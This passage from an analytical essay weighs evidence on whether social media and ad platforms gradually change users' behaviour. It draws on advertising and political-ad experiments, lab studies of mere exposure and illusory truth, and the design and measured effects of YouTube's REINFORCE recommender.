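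In Zuboff's account, platforms change behaviour to make their predictions come true. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes two of the methods she identifies, Skinner's conditioning and herding, which means controlling a person's immediate surroundings so that they do something predictable. A platform that predicts a user will click can send reminders until the user clicks, which makes its forecast look more accurate than it was.

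One of Zuboff's examples supports Lanier's second premise fairly well. In *Pokémon Go*, a 2016 game in which players walk around streets to catch imaginary creatures, businesses bought visits from players by paying to become places in the game. However, the players knew where they were walking, even if some did not know that a restaurant had paid to draw them there.

*Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025), which restates Zuboff's account, emphasises this kind of ignorance. It classes the modification of users' behaviour as manipulation, not merely influence, because users neither know about it nor consent to it. That may be a good reason to object to the practice, but it doesn't show how much the practice changes behaviour.

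Advertisers can easily confuse predicting behaviour with changing it, and the difference affects what they get for their money. For example, a platform might find 1,000 people who have been reading about running shoes, 300 of whom would buy a pair this week without seeing an advertisement. If it shows all of them an ad and 303 buy, it can truthfully report that 30% of the people who saw the ad became customers, but the ad caused only three of the sales. The targeting predicted purchases very well but produced little of the behaviour change that Lanier says the advertiser is buying. Facebook's auction adds to the problem because it favours people who are likely to buy, many of whom would have bought anyway.

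### What advertising achieves

Randomised trials can separate the three sales from the 300. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, where Moakler worked. In such a trial, Facebook withholds a campaign's ads from a random group of eligible users. The difference between this group and the other eligible users gives the lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the number of people taking some action.

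The median lift was 29% for early steps towards a sale, such as viewing a web page, 18% for intermediate steps, and 5% for late ones, such as a purchase. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, a 5% lift means 105 buy it. So Lanier is right that the typical effect is real but slight. Ads seem to be much better at getting people to look than getting them to buy. For the invented product above, a 5% lift would bring in $2 million, well short of the $10 million that Lanier's imaginary company charges.

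Gordon and his colleagues then tried to recover these results without the control groups, as many advertisers have to. They used detailed records of individual users and two statistical methods for comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who did not. The better method gave a median lift of 24% for the late steps, nearly five times the experimental figure, and the other gave 64%. An advertiser who relied on such estimates could overpay for years without finding out, which makes Facebook's revenue weaker evidence of its power over users.

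The trials counted what people did around the time of a campaign. They were not designed to test whether tastes shifted over months or whether buyers noticed the influence. They therefore support the claim that companies sell behaviour change, but give little support to the claim that the change is gradual.

Politics is a harder test, since a campaign may want to change what people think as well as what they buy. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, ran an experiment with Meta, which owns both platforms, on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random group with other ads. On Facebook, a further group lost only the political ads targeted using advertisers' own data. Participants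 knew the study might alter their feeds but not that it was about advertising. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same saw an average of 132 political ads over the six weeks, counting repeats. Removing political ads from other users' feeds had no detectable effect on their political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, participation, turnout or vote. The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarisation, trust and participation, and larger than 0.024 on opinions of Donald Trump. Removing only the targeted ads made no clear difference either, which is evidence against the common fear that targeting makes political ads especially powerful.

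Part of the explanation is that only 26% of the presidential ads were meant to persuade, while 46% were requests for donations. Campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, and independents saw the fewest political ads. This does not fit well with the idea that buyers pay Facebook to nudge undecided voters.

The ads could still have been worth their cost even if their effects were small. They cost $25.10 per thousand showings, or about 2.5 cents each, a little less than the 3.262 cents a hair-wax company pays to reach the teenager in *The Social Dilemma*. At that price, Allcott and colleagues' best estimate for Facebook was about 14 net votes per $1,000, again counting a switched vote as two, but they could not rule out zero or a return as high as 30. They cite an earlier estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 for television.

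At 30 net votes per $1,000, the most favourable rate the experiment allows, the $10 million in Lanier's imaginary offer would buy 300,000 net votes. Americans cast about 158 million votes in 2020, so the buyer would have moved the margin by less than 0.2% of the votes cast, even assuming no diminishing returns. Spending $10 million this way might well decide a close state, but spending it on television advertising might too.

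The experiment does not rule out the gradual change Lanier describes. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans' hostility towards the opposing party has grown by 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978. An effect of 0.043 s.d., the largest they could not exclude, would equal about two years of that growth. If an effect close to that size occurred every six weeks and did not fade, it would matter a great deal. Ads may also have more effect earlier in a campaign, or in elections with more undecided voters. And Meta removed only the ads, so participants still saw all the other posts that their feeds selected.

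### Whether the critics believe the sales pitch

Several critics of the technology companies think Lanier and Zuboff have believed too much of the industry's marketing. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, argues this in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks much of what looks like mind control is companies finding people who already want something, deceiving people, or leaving them no alternative. He also thinks that persuasive tricks work less well once people get used to them, and that monopoly better explains the companies' power.

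Lanier could reply that finding the right people is worth paying for only if the ad then makes some of them act differently. A refrigerator maker gains nothing from finding a family that was going to buy its refrigerator anyway. This reply preserves the four-step argument, and the 5% median lift suggests that ads do change what some people do. But it also makes the claim much less alarming, because buying one brand of refrigerator instead of another hardly changes "who you are", the phrase Lanier uses in the film.

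Tim Hwang, who used to work on AI policy at Google, goes further in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). He compares online advertising, with its opaque trading, widespread fraud and many ads that nobody looks at, to the mortgage market before 2008. If he is right, the companies may be selling a product that barely exists. The errors that Gordon and his colleagues found in non-experimental estimates help explain how such a bubble could last.

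An overpriced product can still work a little, as the trials indicate. Lanier's better answer is that the harm to users does not depend on whether advertisers get value for money. A platform that sells useless ads to credulous companies still earns more when people scroll more, so it has a reason to keep an irritating feed that holds their attention. I find this reply convincing, but it changes the argument, because the damage then comes from engagement and behaviour change is no longer the product in any strict sense.

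Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and only changes the tone from excited to frightened. His 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* includes *The Social Dilemma* and Zuboff's book among its examples. Lanier might point to the insiders he quotes in *Ten Arguments*, including Sean Parker and Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former vice president for user growth, who spoke of feeling "tremendous guilt" about what the company had done to society. Such admissions are useful evidence of what executives were trying to do. They are weaker evidence that it worked, because former executives are flattered by the belief that they overpowered human psychology. Trials with control groups are therefore a better answer to Vinsel.

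In its 2020 reply to the film, Facebook disputes that users are the product. It says that advertising keeps the service free and that it does not sell people's information to advertisers. The second point does not answer Lanier, whose argument does not depend on data being sold. Aza Raskin, a designer who also appears in the film, says there that Facebook has no interest in giving its data away because its money comes from the predictions it makes with them.

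The company made a stronger point when it noted that Netflix, which distributed the film, also uses an algorithm to recommend things to watch, including *The Social Dilemma*. Lanier would answer that Netflix's viewers were paying for the service. He had praised Netflix for that reason in 2018, and wanted social media to move to subscriptions, with help for people who could not afford them. Since 2022 Netflix has also sold a cheaper subscription with advertisements, so part of its business now relies on the advertising model he objects to.

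Subscriptions would remove the third party in Lanier's first premise, but not necessarily the feed's effects. A subscription service also has a reason to keep people coming back, and it can score its recommendations on viewing time just as an advertising business does. If that scoring causes the bad temper, removing advertisers might not end it.

The same question about who pays applies to AI companions, which Lanier discussed in a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You". According to WORLD's *Falling in love with AI?*, he addressed the essay mainly to his fellow Silicon Valley futurists. A companion that earned a commission on whatever it recommended would fit his four steps more closely than a feed does, because a single system would hold the user's attention and make the sale. A companion that its user paid for would not fit the steps, although its maker would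 still profit if the user became too attached to cancel.

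## Laboratory experiments on repeated exposure

Lanier's argument depends on small exposures adding up. Psychologists studied this long before recommendation feeds existed, mostly by showing people the same thing several times and asking what they thought of it. Repetition makes people like things more and believe claims more, but each additional repetition soon adds very little.

### Liking what is familiar

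In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the social psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that seeing something repeatedly is enough to make people like it more, even if they learn nothing about it and get no reward. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

In one experiment, Zajonc told 72 people that he was studying how they pronounced foreign words. Each person saw ten supposedly Turkish words, such as "nansoma", on cards. Two appeared once, two appeared twice, and the other three pairs appeared 5, 10 and 25 times, which made 86 trials in random order. The experimenter showed each card for about two seconds and read the word aloud, and the participant repeated it. Zajonc then said that the words were adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each of the ten words, and two they had never seen, meant something bad or good.

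Some words sound nicer than others, so Zajonc showed each word often to some participants and rarely to others. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice. If repetition made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 4,096.

The participants might have preferred words they had learned to pronounce. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and found the effect for 11 of the 12. With yearbook photographs of men, he found it for nine of the 12. He also describes an experiment in which women saw slides of nonsense syllables and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings labelled with them. They tended to pick the box whose label they had seen more often.

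The ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 10 should matter about as much as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. If someone has already seen a word 1,000 times, seeing it ten more times increases their exposure by only 1%. By the same arithmetic, a feed might make its users like an unknown singer or a new brand of trainers more, but it could do little to make them like a president whose face they have seen every day for years.

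Later research mostly supports the effect. Across the studies published in the twenty years after Zajonc's paper, the average correlation between exposure and liking was about 0.26, equivalent to roughly half a standard deviation. But one study, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, followed the methods of successful experiments with faces and found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition.

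Liking also falls again if repetition goes on long enough. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curve estimates from 81 articles and found that liking followed an upside-down U as exposures increased. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) puts the peak at about 62 exposures. It also cites an analysis of advertising in which attitudes improved for about ten exposures and then got worse.

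### Whether people have to notice

Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, found that repeated exposure seemed to increase liking more when people did not recognise what they had seen, which would fit Lanier's word "imperceptible" well. Bornstein and a colleague later tested this by showing people images for either 5 or 500 milliseconds. People could not recognise the briefer images afterwards, but repetition increased their liking for those images more than for the others.

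This finding has not held up well. Fox and Burns could not reproduce the effect for images that people failed to recognise. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, used a better method of hiding images. They showed a face to one eye while flashing coloured patterns at the other, so that most viewers saw only the patterns. This let them show hidden and visible faces for the same length of time, and they asked after every trial whether the viewer had seen a face. Visible faces became more pleasant the more often people saw them, by 0.86 standard deviations on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.06 for hidden faces, which is indistinguishable from zero.

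In that experiment, 64% of the students saw at least one face that was supposed to be hidden. Earlier studies usually checked for this with a recognition test at the end, which would not have identified these students. Some of the older evidence for unconscious effects may therefore come from people who glimpsed the images and forgot them. De Zilva and colleagues concede that their method might block more of the brain's processing than a very brief flash does, so the question is not fully settled. One of their earlier experiments, which used meaningless outlines, found no reliable difference between hidden and visible images.

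Feed users can see the posts, so it matters more whether they realise that familiarity is making them like something. Bornstein and his colleague found that the effect of repeated exposure weakened when they told people that they had seen all the images before, and grew when they told people that all the images were new. People apparently discount a feeling of liking if they can attribute it to familiarity. In the same way, someone may discount their liking for a song if they realise it comes from hearing the song in every third video this month, but will not if they think they have simply discovered a good song.

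### Choosing a name from the headlines

Mere exposure can also affect a choice between imaginary politicians. In *Headlines win elections* (2023), Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues asked people to click through 40 pages of an invented newspaper and keep track of five share prices, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the best performer. The headlines were irrelevant to this task, but each contained the name Smith or Jones. For each participant, one name appeared in 95% of the headlines or, in the last of four experiments, in all of them. Participants then voted for Smith or Jones as the country's leader.

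Participants clearly preferred the candidate whose name appeared more often when the news was neutral or mildly positive. In the first experiment, the reported effect size corresponds to about four votes in five for that candidate. When the news was decidedly negative, neither candidate had a clear advantage.

The voters knew nothing else about Smith or Jones, not even their parties, and voted immediately after reading. Pfister and colleagues contrast their result with a field experiment on Twitter, in which people followed a politician's account for a month. The participants came to feel more positive about the politician, but the researchers who ran that experiment found no effect on how they voted.

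### Believing what is repeated

Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and her colleagues asked people to judge plausible statements, some true and some false (such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"), in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest were new each time. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes, people came to find the repeated statements more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true.

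The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is fluency, the ease with which people process information. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is reasonable, since most of what people hear repeatedly is probably correct. Researchers have also made statements seem truer without repeating them, by printing them in a font that is easier to read.

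In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand tested the effect with material closer to what people see on social media, using fabricated headlines from the 2016 US presidential election. As Hassan and Barber recount, seeing a headline beforehand made people more likely to believe it, even when it carried a warning label or clashed with their politics.

The most complete estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The estimate was 0.41 for ordinary statements, most of them trivia, but only 0.17 for headlines, where the lower end of the margin of error was close to zero. Ye and colleagues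 suggest that the format of social media posts may make readers more wary, and that researchers did not always choose ambiguous headlines. Either way, the estimate for headlines is the better guide to a news feed.

The effect of repetition was 0.47 when people simply read a statement the first time they saw it, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. This is a concern for feeds, because hardly anyone assesses the accuracy of each post while scrolling. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false, or came from an unreliable source, often reversed the effect, although simple "false" labels had no reliable influence in the few experiments that tested them.

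The effect lasts for at least a month. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people and found it immediately and after a day, a week and a month. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week. The effect may fade over time, but the decline was uneven and they could not reliably separate it from other differences between the studies.

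### Twenty-seven repetitions of the same fact

Few researchers had used more than three repetitions until Hassan and Barber ran two experiments with many more. In the second, 57 people saw obscure but true facts up to 27 times in a session lasting just over an hour. A week later they rated how truthful these facts and some new ones seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if every exposure had added as much as the first.

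| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating | Gain per additional exposure | Rating under simple accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.065 | 9.22 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.007 | 14.80 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.017 | 20.38 |

The first exposure produced half of the total gain. The next eight together added 0.52 points, and the 18 after that added only 0.09, which could easily be chance. If each exposure had added as much as the first, the score would have reached an impossible 20.38 on a six-point scale.

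Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic:

rating = a + b ln(1 + n)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, a is the rating of a new statement, and b sets how much repetition raises the rating. Fitting this formula to the five averages gives b as about 0.33, so each doubling of 1 + n adds about 0.23 points. If the curve continued that far, raising the rating by one more point after 27 exposures would take about 560 exposures in total. The real curve may be even flatter, because the ratings had almost stopped rising after nine exposures.

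This is evidence against Lanier's comparison with compound interest, and even against the weaker idea that a thousand nudges have a thousand times the effect of one. An advertiser who has already shown someone the same claim nine times would probably gain more by showing it to someone else.

A feed can avoid the problem by varying the claim. Suppose it has 27 places to fill. Filling them all with one statement raises belief in that statement by 1.23 points, while filling them with 27 different statements raises belief in each by 0.62 points, or 16.7 in total. If all the statements flattered the same party, a reader might end up with a noticeably different picture of politics without having changed their mind much about any one thing. Small gains across many beliefs are the most plausible way for the laboratory effects to add up to something like the change Lanier describes, but the experiment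 used unrelated trivia, so it cannot show whether such gains combine into a changed attitude.

The statements would have to make different points, not just use different words. Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a statement worked at least as well as repeating it exactly. A rephrased claim therefore benefits from the earlier versions, but the gains should diminish as they do with exact repetition.

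Heavy repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment with a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme claimed, up to seven times, that such loans had reduced poverty. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief in it.

### Small steps and shifting standards

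Besides repeating messages, a feed might change people gradually by showing them slightly more extreme material each week. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland's *Social Judgment* (1961) gives a reason to think this could work. In their theory, people use their own position as an anchor for judging messages. The positions around it that they find tolerable form a latitude of acceptance, and positions further away form a latitude of rejection. People assimilate a message close to their own view, seeing it as closer than it is. They see a distant message as even more distant and tend to dismiss it as unfair.

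In a hypothetical example, a person starts at 40 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy. She rejects any message more than 10 points from her current position and otherwise moves a fifth of the way towards it. A message at 80 doesn't move her, but one at 50 moves her to 42, and the next, at 52, moves her to 44. After twenty messages, each 10 points ahead of her current position, she reaches 80.

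Her gradual shift depends on every step being permanent and on nobody showing her messages from the other side. Assimilation could also prevent the shift, because if she misreads a slightly more extreme post as what she already thinks, she has little reason to change her view.

Later experiments support the theory only in part. People often change less when a message is very far from their view, but how far it has to be varies a lot. In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave people an essay recommending fewer than eight hours' sleep a night. The version attributed to a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist had the most influence when it recommended one hour, and the version attributed to the director of a YMCA had the most when it recommended three. This suggests that people who trust a source will sometimes change their view a great deal without being led there gradually.

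The standards people use to judge things can also change gradually. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify dots as blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to object to innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist.

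Of these laboratory findings, this one comes closest to a change in perception that people cannot easily detect in themselves. A feed that filtered out most abuse might lead its users to take offence at milder remarks, though that would probably be an acceptable side effect of a sensible policy.

Evidence for prevalence-induced concept change is still somewhat thin outside the original experiments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that studies of visual search usually find the opposite, with people becoming less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology papers, failed to reproduce a related result about judgements of body size, but thought this was probably because too few of its images fell in the range where the effect was likely. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*,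 note that some people, especially older adults, don't show the effect. In March 2026 a researcher reported on the website of FORRT, a network that promotes replication, that he had reproduced the first of Levari's studies. The site also carried a call for collaborators to repeat the work with new data.

### What carries over to a feed

Some features of a feed should make repetition more effective than it is in the laboratory. People make little effort to judge what they read while scrolling, and the illusory truth effect is largest under that condition. Their exposures are also spread over weeks. Hassan and Barber presented all of their repetitions within about an hour, and they mention preliminary results suggesting that spaced repetitions work better.

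A recommender that tracks clicks might also avoid the downward part of the liking curve, where more exposure makes people like something less. A psychologist who has decided on 100 exposures will show the picture 100 times even if participants get bored, whereas a feed can drop a singer when people start scrolling past and bring her back a month later. It can do this by responding to falling engagement, without a model of mere exposure.

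By contrast, the mixture of posts in a feed limits how far a user moves. Most experiments repeat a claim with nobody contradicting it, while a user who sees a post praising a policy may see three attacking it the same morning. In the example of the woman at 40, alternating messages 10 points ahead of her and 10 points behind would leave her almost exactly where she began. A feed has to be lopsided to move someone far in one direction. Feeds often are, but usually less so than an experiment in which one name appears in 95% of the headlines.

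Users also choose part of what they see. Psychologists assign exposures at random in the laboratory, whereas a feed shows cycling videos mostly to people who already watch them. Experiments that randomly change feeds avoid this self-selection, but those on political attitudes change many posts at once, so they measure something broader than the effect of repetition.

Most of these experiments last from a few minutes to a few weeks, and those with long delays usually test whether one early session still has an effect, not what happens when exposure continues. Zajonc describes one of the few long studies of continued exposure, now a century old, in which two researchers played jazz and classical records to their students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical music more, but their liking for jazz did not change. Zajonc put little trust in studies of this kind because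 the teachers had often announced their own preferences first and the students could hear one another's opinions.

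## YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender

YouTube had two billion monthly users by 2019, and software makes many of the decisions about what they see and how often. Part of that software uses reinforcement learning. Such a recommender could in principle earn rewards by changing its users, so critics often cite YouTube's as a system built to do that. Google has published enough about the method to show roughly what it rewards, and several research teams have tested whether YouTube's recommendations change viewers.

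### From watch time to reinforcement learning

When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in March 2012, its recommender began to favour videos that people would finish. *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019) reports that within weeks total watch time was growing while the number of views fell. A month after the switch, YouTube let all creators earn money from advertising, which only vetted channels could do before. Although YouTube did not intend either decision to help the far right, the newspaper argues that far-right creators were well placed to profit from both because many already made long video essays and podcasts.

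In 2015 Google Brain, an AI research division of YouTube's parent company, began rebuilding the recommender around neural networks. Current and former employees told the newspaper that the new version worked well but tended to keep people in niches by recommending more of what they had already watched until they got bored. The researchers wondered whether people would watch for longer if the recommender led them to other parts of the site.

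Google tried a reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), first posted in December 2018, describes how the company adapted it. Google also tried other reinforcement-learning methods. Boutilier's 2019 talk, *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, described a large experiment on YouTube with one called SlateQ.

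### What the recommender rewards

REINFORCE needs a state, an action and a reward. In YouTube's version, the state s is a list of numbers that summarises a user's history, and a neural network updates it as the user watches. The action a is recommending one video out of millions. The reward r reflects several things users do, such as clicking and watching. Google has not published the formula for r, but a video that the user doesn't click has a reward of zero.

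The system also needs a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of recommending video a to a user in state s:

π(a|s) = exp(s · vₐ) / Σ exp(s · v_b)

Here vₐ is a list of numbers describing video a, and s · vₐ is large when the video suits the user's history. The sum covers every video b the system could recommend, so the probabilities add up to 1.

To judge a recommendation, the system adds up the reward from that video and from what the user does next:

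Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the reward is minutes watched and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One viewer watches a comedy sketch for 10 minutes and leaves, so it scores 10. Another watches 6 minutes of a shipwreck documentary, then 8 minutes of a second video and 12 of a third. The documentary scores 6 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 12 = 22.92, because its score includes part of the later viewing.

Training then adjusts the policy in proportion to

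Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers to make that recommendation more likely. Rₜ sets the size of the adjustment, which is 2.3 times as large for the documentary as for the sketch. After many millions of adjustments, the recommender favours videos that tend to precede a lot of viewing, whatever the reason.

Chen and colleagues added up the rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, which covers a long evening of watching but not a taste that develops over weeks. In the earlier example of a viewer who comes to like a political talk show, this recommender would count the minutes lost on the first day but not the later gains. The period is much longer than in a system that scores one video at a time, but still far too short for the recommender to be rewarded directly for the slow change Lanier describes.

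### Learning from older recommenders' choices

Chen and colleagues trained YouTube's recommender mostly on logs of what earlier versions and other recommenders had shown, because a new recommender that learned by trying things at random on users would show them a lot of unsuitable videos. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines such methods as off-policy, because they learn about one policy from data that another policy generated.

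The logs are biased towards videos the old systems showed often. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points, where the old recommender showed the 1-point video ten times as often as the 10-point one. A system that learns from these logs without correction ends up choosing each video in proportion to its points multiplied by how often the old system showed it. This product is 10 × 1 for the best video and 1 × 10 for the worst, so the new system recommends both equally often, about 4.5% of the time each.

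The remedy is to multiply each example by π(a|s)/β(a|s), where β is the probability that the old systems would have shown the video. If the old systems showed a video 1% of the time and the new one would show it 5% of the time, each logged example counts five times. With this correction, the simulated recommender learned to choose the 10-point video. The real logs did not include β, so the team trained another part of the network to estimate it. They also capped the ratio at about 20, because a few rare videos that happened to do well could otherwise distort training.

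A complete correction would include a similar ratio for every later recommendation and account for the different states that users reach under the old and new policies. Chen and colleagues left these out because multiplying so many ratios makes the estimates very unstable. The system therefore learns what tended to follow a video when older recommenders were choosing the next ones. This makes it poorly suited to discovering a long series of videos that leads users to a new taste, where each video is valuable only because of the ones that come later.

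Their last adjustment allows for the fact that YouTube shows a page of suggestions at once. It multiplies each push by

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

where K is the number of suggestions and π is the current probability of choosing the video. With K = 16, the value used on YouTube, a video with a 1% probability gets a push almost 14 times as strong as before. One with a 30% probability gets less than a tenth of the ordinary push, since it will almost certainly appear somewhere on the page anyway. This leaves room for other videos the user might like.

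### Gains of less than one percent

Chen and colleagues tested each change on YouTube for several days, comparing users who got the new version with users who got the existing one.

| Change to the recommender | Effect on watch time | Effect on number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in what it recommends, with training on the results | +0.07% | Not published |
| Correction for older recommenders' choices | No significant change | +0.53% |
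| Adjustment for a page of suggestions | +0.85% | −0.16% |

For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.85% is about 31 seconds. This is a very small change for the average viewer, but it adds up to a large gain for a company of YouTube's size. The change could be bigger for a few people.

In every test, both groups had recommenders with the same reward. The figures therefore show the value of correcting for biased data, but not whether adding up rewards over several hours made people watch more than scoring one video at a time would have. The REINFORCE model was also only one of many that proposed videos for the shortlist, so even if it strongly favoured certain videos, the ranking stage might have filtered them out.

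Chen and colleagues say they aim to maximise users' long-term satisfaction, and they take the 0.53% increase in videos viewed as a sign that people were getting more enjoyment. That reading is generous, because total watch time hardly changed. People were therefore watching slightly less of each video on average, and may have had more trouble finding one they liked.

In the paper, Chen and colleagues observe that users' preferences shift all the time and that the system has to keep up, but they neither claim that the recommender changes what people like nor report a test of whether it does. In their simulations they assume, for simplicity, that recommendations leave the user's state unchanged.

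### The argument over "a different state"

At an AI conference in February 2019, Minmin Chen said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state," contrasting this with recommending familiar content. She called REINFORCE YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. The New York Times reported her remarks that June and described the system as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". A jury in Los Angeles has since considered similar accusations, and YouTube appealed the verdict in July 2026, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

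A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the best launch in two years. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by removing a bias towards popular content. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, thought it sounded dystopian for a company to boast of its power to put viewers in a different state.

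Part of the trouble is the technical term "state", which means a summary of the user's history. Any video a user watches therefore changes the state, even a video about beekeeping that the user hates. The name REINFORCE also sounds more ominous than it should. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published it in 1992 as a general method for training neural networks by trial and feedback, and it works with any reward an engineer chooses.

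But Chen was contrasting the new state with familiar content, so she probably meant more than an updated list of numbers. In a later paper, *Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen (2021) lists introducing users to new interests and tastes as one of the roles of exploration, which means recommending things without knowing how users will receive them. This is fairly good evidence that at least one of the system's designers wanted to broaden what people liked. In the terms used here, that is an intended change, though a much more benign one than Ditum feared.

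There is also support for YouTube's explanation. After the correction for older recommenders' choices, the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos nearly tripled. Chen and colleagues describe this as a remedy for a "rich get richer" problem, which is close to what the spokesman said. The two accounts are compatible, since a recommender that relies less on popular videos will also show people more unfamiliar ones. But the spokesman's version is incomplete, because the team judged its changes largely by watch time, and employees said the project began with a worry that users were getting bored.

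Exploration can also be useful without changing anyone's tastes. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a very large short-video platform in which exploration helped by enlarging the pool of videos available to recommend. The paper notes that ordinary tests miss this benefit, so they often show no gain in engagement from exploration, or even a loss.

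So Chen's remark shows that the designers wanted to lead people to new material and keep them watching, but not that they wanted to change anybody's politics or that the system had learned to do so. Such a recommender could still lead some film fans to a video complaining of left-wing bias in a *Star Wars* film, and the newspaper argues that far-right creators knew such videos could win people over. On the published evidence, any political change would have been a side effect, unless the people won over also watched more within a few hours.

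### Caleb Cain's 12,000 videos

The newspaper's main example was Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old college dropout from West Virginia. Late in 2014, YouTube recommended him a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who also campaigned against feminism. Cain, then a liberal, went on to watch many other right-wing creators. In 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than twice as many as the year before, and he mostly watched far-right channels. In 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who imitated the style of the right-wing ones, and they changed his mind again.

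Cain gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. The log is unusually good evidence about one person, but it begins in 2015, after the recommendation that started the story, and it cannot show what he would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. Journalists seek out people like Cain because their lives changed dramatically, so his case cannot show how often such changes happen.

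The dates also make him a poor example of what REINFORCE does. According to the newspaper, his move to the right was complete by the November 2016 election. If the system was the most successful launch of the two years before February 2019, it probably arrived after the election. It was more likely running in 2018, when YouTube was recommending the videos that led him back to the left.

The change in Cain's politics was "gradual" but only partly "imperceptible". He seems to have noticed it without attributing it to YouTube. He could hardly have missed it, because he was arguing about it with his liberal friends, but at the time he felt that he was "chasing uncomfortable truths", and he described himself as brainwashed only later.

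In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger thinks supply and demand explain more of Cain's conversion than the algorithm does. He asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent it. Molyneux was already popular, and a curious viewer could have worked through all of his videos without recommendations. From about 2013 to 2017, YouTube had many far-right videos in the irreverent style Cain liked and very few left-wing ones. Cain's warehouse job also let him listen to videos all day.

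Munger is persuasive about the range of videos on offer, which no recommender could have changed overnight, but less so about how a particular person comes to see them. Cain had gone to YouTube for help with depression and a lack of money, and the recommender selected the man who offered that help.

### Automated viewers

Researchers can study recommendations on a larger scale with sock puppets, automated accounts that watch videos and record what YouTube suggests. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened the homepage, and afterwards followed YouTube's top suggestion up to 20 times in a row.

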